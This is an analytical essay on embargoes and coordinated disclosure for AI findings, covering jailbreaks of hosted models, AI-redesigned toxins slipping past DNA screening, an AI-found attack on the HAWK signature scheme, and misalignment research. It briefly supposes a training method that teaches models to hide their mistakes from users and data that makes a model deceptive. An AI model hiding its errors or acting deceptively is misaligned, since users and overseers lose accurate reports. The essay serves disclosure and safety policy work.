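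| Flaw in open weights | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Never, though other defences may improve | Yes, since anyone can study the model | Only if few defenders need to know | The finder |
| Dangerous capability | Defenders can prepare, but the capability remains | Months or years | Yes, once they have a similar model | Hard, since many organisations must prepare | Usually the developer |
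| Training method that makes models misaligned | Everyone who uses the method | Unknown, since a fix may need new research | Matters little, since the harm needs no attacker | Hard, since many developers use the method | Usually the researchers |

A jailbreak of a hosted model comes closest to meeting every condition, so an embargo of days or weeks usually makes sense. But the finding may never be published, because some bounty programs let the company refuse publication permanently.

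A flaw shared by many models needs a single publication date, so that the first developer to fix it doesn't disclose it while other developers' customers are still vulnerable. Dangerous capabilities and bad training methods are harder cases for an embargo, because no company can release a patch for either.

### Doubts about borrowing from software security

AI researchers argued over software's disclosure rules well before they worried about jailbreaks. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

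Critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. Two master's students at Brown University built their own copy of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do so too. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that delays for software vulnerabilities often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that both sides of the debate over publishing AI research had borrowed too many ideas from computer security. They asked whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. For software vulnerabilities, publication often helps defenders more, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. This depends on several premises, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted each of them for AI research.

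One premise of an embargo is that defenders can easily fix the weakness. Engineers can often patch software within weeks, the patch removes the fault completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. AI misuse, however, often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The vulnerability was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

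Some researchers hoped that publishing a model would help people build software to detect AI-generated speech and text. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that attackers can use a detector too. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its articles through a detector and found that the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards. Even a good detector may be impractical. Checking phone calls for fake voices, for example, could mean monitoring private conversations and raising some false alarms.

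The case for disclosure is also stronger if attackers would have learned of the weakness anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was more likely for a software bug than for a scientific discovery. A hostile state might employ researchers who could reproduce new AI work, but most wrongdoers couldn't reproduce it. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves.

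Publishing a finding helps defenders less if they could have discovered it themselves. For AI misuse on a large platform, the main defender may be a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could probably make the same discovery.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so their argument isn't a complete case for withholding research.

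Their doubts about fixes apply better to published models and methods than to flaws in a hosted product. Their own framework favours disclosure when one company can correct a weakness centrally, as it can with many jailbreaks of hosted models.

AI has also changed who belongs in the Goldilocks zone. It adds people by helping the unskilled use published research, and removes people by helping the skilled make the discoveries themselves. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

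*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) also argues that the software disclosure process needs substantial changes for AI, but mainly because it is hard to prove that an AI flaw exists. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that AI researchers should also learn from more secretive fields, such as biosecurity.

The hardest disagreement is about research that somebody else will soon publish. Researchers often say that withholding it would achieve nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good test if the field can agree on a rule. Without a shared rule, a laboratory that waits six months achieves little when a competitor publishes after one month.

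### Warning defenders about a dangerous capability

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, apply coordinated disclosure to model capabilities. A capability counts as dual-use if it poses a serious risk to public safety or security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Such a capability may also help defenders, since people who write patches can use the same model as attackers to find vulnerabilities.

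Researchers interviewed 66 experts and proposed a process with three roles. A finder reports the capability to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The finder may be the developer, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders, such as government agencies, other AI companies and firms that make DNA to order.

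In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its new model is far better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The government and the developer can then use the model to find weaknesses in the infrastructure before attackers have a similar model.

Other defenders have different jobs. Governments could test whether comparable models have the same capability or ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully. The developer could restrict access to the model and protect its parameters from theft. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run the model.

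These measures take time, and O'Brien and colleagues say that at least one of two conditions must hold in the meantime: malicious people don't yet know that the capability exists, or they can't get access to a model that has it. An ordinary embargo relies on the first condition. Anthropic relied on the second in April 2026, when it publicly described what Claude Mythos Preview could do but gave the model only to selected organisations.

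Unlike secrecy, restricting access lets outsiders discuss the danger and prepare for it, but it stops working when another developer builds a comparable model and releases it with weak safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to happen eventually because the cost of reproducing earlier leading models keeps falling.

It is difficult to choose an end date for an embargo on a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders "maximal time" before the public learns of the capability, but a disclosure deadline limits that time to make slow defenders hurry. If a hundred hospitals need to improve their security, publication may also be the only practical way to tell them all.

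The proposal also needs a clear definition of a dangerous capability, and many of the experts complained that existing definitions were too vague. Companies may report everything if they fear punishment for silence, or nothing if they doubt that the law protects them.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A Microsoft-led project shows how an embargo can work for a danger outside the AI model. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for the genes of toxins and dangerous viruses. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry in autumn 2023 that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that this software would no longer detect it.

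*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) confirms that the screening software couldn't reliably detect the redesigned sequences. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in some tests every variant of the poison ricin got through.

The team sent its sequences to four developers whose screening software had missed hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that after the developers patched their programs, each missed only a few percent. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* adds that DNA companies around the world received the fix.

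The companies learned of the problem as partners in the research. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, among others. Microsoft's list of publications includes a December 2024 preprint on the process and its results, so the companies almost certainly received private notice in the 14 months before that. *Science* published the full paper on 2 October 2025.

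By then the weakness had been public for ten months, but the team still restricted access to the data that would help an attacker most, including the redesigned toxin sequences. Anyone who wants this data must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an outside organisation that decides who may see it.

This case met most of the conditions for an embargo. A small number of software developers could make the fix and had a strong interest in doing so, and the researchers wanted to publish. The risk of rediscovery weakened the case for an embargo, because anyone could download the protein-design tools. The fix was also incomplete. A few percent of the sequences still got through, and DNA companies didn't benefit unless they installed the update.

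It is uncertain how dangerous the sequences were. The team used another AI tool to predict whether the redesigned proteins would fold into the right shape, but a protein with the right shape may still not work as a poison. The notice still wasn't premature, because improving the screening was worthwhile even if only some of the proteins would have worked.

### The attack on HAWK

The second case concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to stay secure against quantum computers, and no product used it yet.

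HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *HAWK* (May 2025), van Gent and Pulles described a new line of attack based on the lattice's symmetries. An attacker who knew an extra symmetry could search a lattice of about half the size, but they knew of no such symmetry in HAWK.

Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who directed it wasn't an expert on lattices. Straznickas and Weis report in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is about four trillion times fewer operations, but still far too many for any computer. They recovered keys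 for HAWK-256, a smaller version meant for practice, within a few hours on one server.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 May | NIST, the US standards agency, moves HAWK into the third round of its competition |
| June | Anthropic sends its attack to HAWK's designers |
| 25 June | Another team publishes a different attack |
| 5 July | An outside researcher shows that this attack probably doesn't work as described |
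| 17 July | An anonymous paper describes a third, weaker attack |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes its attack with working code |
| 29 July | HAWK's designers withdraw it from the competition |

The designers had between four and eight weeks' notice. This is a range because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) doesn't give the exact day in June when Anthropic told them. Anthropic also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It told the competition's public mailing list on the day it published.

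HAWK's designers couldn't use the advance notice to write a patch. When they withdrew the scheme, they explained that doubling the size of its parameters would restore its security but make it too inefficient to compete with other schemes (The Hacker News, 2026). They used at least part of the notice to review the attack, and Straznickas and Weis thank them for correcting how the paper credited earlier work.

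A short delay was reasonable because a false claim could have damaged HAWK unfairly. The delay probably also explains why the designers were able to decide within a day of publication. But secrecy did almost nothing for users' safety, because nobody depended on HAWK, and Anthropic could have published in June without endangering anyone.

The embargo also nearly lost its purpose because two other attacks on HAWK appeared while Anthropic's was still private. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that one came from an anonymous paper, whose author later said GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with little human guidance. That attack used different mathematics from Anthropic's, so it wasn't strictly a rediscovery, but it showed that other people were using AI to search the same scheme.

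Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) mentions that a human reached similar results "later that week". If this was the week of publication, that person may already have seen Anthropic's paper. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, took the human's result as a sign that the last step was easier than finding the right direction, which van Gent and Pulles had done publicly a year earlier.

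Anthropic asks in its announcement what researchers should do when a model breaks cryptography that people are already using. An embargo would work badly in that case. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* estimates that most organisations would need years to change an algorithm throughout their systems, and that some equipment could never be changed. With an illustrative 50% chance of rediscovery each year, the finding would have only a 3% chance of staying secret for five years.

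Researchers could instead withhold the attack for a while and warn everyone to stop using the algorithm. This would start the replacement sooner, but skilled attackers would learn exactly where to look, and many organisations would refuse to pay for the replacement without seeing proof.

### What secrecy costs science and policy

Few people can check a finding while it is secret, and even careful researchers make mistakes. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) published the attack of 25 June in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. They argued that HAWK was fundamentally insecure because the time needed to break it grew too slowly with its size. Their argument relied on four assumptions they had not yet tested, and they wrote that "we do not claim that HAWK is broken".

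In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing the attack with two AI models over about 48 hours. If Nelson and colleagues were right, doubling the size of the problem would multiply the number of attempts by about eight. In his experiment, a related quantity rose about 360-fold. He traced the discrepancy to one of the four assumptions and published his analysis ten days after the original paper.

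One member of Nelson's team later acknowledged that the assumption was invalid. If the team had shown the attack only to HAWK's designers, the designers might have found the same mistake, but they would have had to do all the checking themselves. Because the team published the attack, a stranger with the right skills could volunteer to check it.

Checking a finding can also take longer than discovering it. In the same announcement as the HAWK attack, Anthropic described an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A company that keeps many such findings private could run out of people able to check them.

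Secrecy can also waste other researchers' work. For several weeks, HAWK's designers knew of a serious weakness that most people studying the scheme didn't know about. The loss was probably small, because the embargo was short and people learned something from the other attacks. It would be larger if a company kept a finding secret for a year while others built products or research projects on the flawed method.

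Policymakers have a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues quote US Representative Ted Lieu, who said that being scared of advanced models was not enough for him to write legislation, and that he would first need to know which harm it should prevent. If only developers have the evidence, lawmakers must rely on summaries from the companies they might regulate. A company could exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful, or play it down to avoid a new law.

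An embargo can go badly, as in the Fable 5 decision, when officials withdrew a widely used model because of a report that almost no independent expert had read. Publishing the report earlier might have let outsiders settle the dispute over how severe the jailbreak was, but it would also have told attackers about it while the model was still available.

The main argument for an embargo is that a working attack can't be withdrawn once it is published, while a finding kept secret unnecessarily can still be released later. If defenders need two weeks to respond and attackers could use the finding the same day, it is reasonable to accept two weeks of weaker scrutiny.

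An embargo has fewer drawbacks if researchers publish the claim without the attack, as the protein team did. They can report what they tested, how often it worked and who has been told, while withholding the prompts, code or sequences. But outsiders can check only part of such a claim and have to trust the researchers, or whoever controls access to the material, for the rest.

### Why misalignment findings usually shouldn't wait

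Suppose researchers find that a training method sometimes teaches models to hide their mistakes from users. The method comes from a published paper, and dozens of developers use it. No vendor's patch would solve the problem, and the method's inventors can't make anyone else stop using it.

Rediscovery by an attacker matters little here, because the flaw harms users even without an attacker. The main risk is that developers will keep using the training method during the embargo. If ten developers each start a training run with it every three months, a 90-day embargo adds about ten affected models. Some of these may be open-weight models, which cannot be recalled after release.

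Shevlane and Dafoe briefly discuss this kind of harm in an appendix. They suggest that researchers who build a text generator that tends to produce offensive text could delay publication until they have corrected it. This makes sense while the researchers have the only copy of the flawed system. Once other people use the same method, the delay keeps them from learning that their own systems may have the same flaw.

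Findings about misalignment also need more checking than most software bugs. If a method has a bad effect in one training run out of five, a laboratory that repeats the experiment five times has a 33% chance of never seeing the effect. It would need about 20 runs to reduce that chance to 1%. Few laboratories can afford 20 large training runs, but several could share the work if they knew about the finding.

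The risk of false alarms is a real objection to publishing quickly. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report based on an unrepresentative sample can destroy trust in a model that works well. A false alarm might also lead developers to abandon a good training method for a worse one. Nelson and colleagues handled this risk sensibly by publishing their untested assumptions along with their claim, and misalignment researchers can do the same.

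A short period of private notice is useful if the finding concerns one company's model. The developer may know of an error in the experiment or be able to correct the model within days. Two weeks would usually be enough to check the facts. The researchers should agree on the publication date before they share the result, because a company has a commercial reason to ask for more time.

Some misalignment findings also contain a usable attack. For example, training data that reliably makes a model deceptive could help someone sabotage a model. The researchers could publish the result and how they measured it but limit access to the data. The decision is harder when someone could rebuild the data from the description alone, because withholding the data would then protect very little.

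Developers will often be the first to notice misalignment because outsiders don't see the model during training. In those cases, no independent finder is waiting to publish, so the developer doesn't face the pressure a vendor usually does. This is a reason to require developers to publish such findings, or at least to show them to someone who can publish them.

### Dates, recipients and extensions

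An embargo with a fixed end date works well for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can usually fix it in time. For a dangerous capability, publishing every detail after 90 days could be reckless, because nobody can predict when hospitals or power companies will be ready.

The embargo terms could instead require a public summary on that date, covering the capability, the evidence for it and the defences still missing. Sensitive details could stay private until a second date. The developer would probably write the summary, though, and could make it too vague to be useful.

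Telling several parties at the start makes it harder for any one of them to suppress a finding, lets them check each other, and warns every developer whose system has the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that finders currently usually have to arrange this themselves.

However, each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, and some recipients have interests of their own. Anthropic shared its HAWK finding with the US government before publishing it. This was harmless because nobody used the scheme. If the attack had worked on a cipher in daily use, an intelligence agency might have preferred to exploit it, and foreign users would have had good reason to object.

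The party asking for a longer embargo usually benefits from the delay, and independent control of extensions addresses this conflict of interest. Cattell and colleagues propose a panel to settle disputes over whether a reported flaw is real. The vendor could show the panel confidential data that the finder may not see. In unusual cases, the panel could also decide that a flaw is serious enough to make public.

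The same panel could rule on requests to extend an embargo. It should have to set a new date for each extension and publish the number it grants. If it hasn't decided by the old date, publication should go ahead, because otherwise the panel's delay would extend the embargo by default.

Such a panel would need experts in subjects as different as toxins and cryptography, and many of the best ones work for AI developers or depend on their funding. IBBIS shows that an outside body can control sensitive material, but it isn't fully independent of the research it guards, since one of its staff contributed to the protein project. A panel could also bind only people who had accepted its rules. Nelson and colleagues had no part in Anthropic's embargo, and no panel could have stopped them from publishing an attack on HAWK during it.
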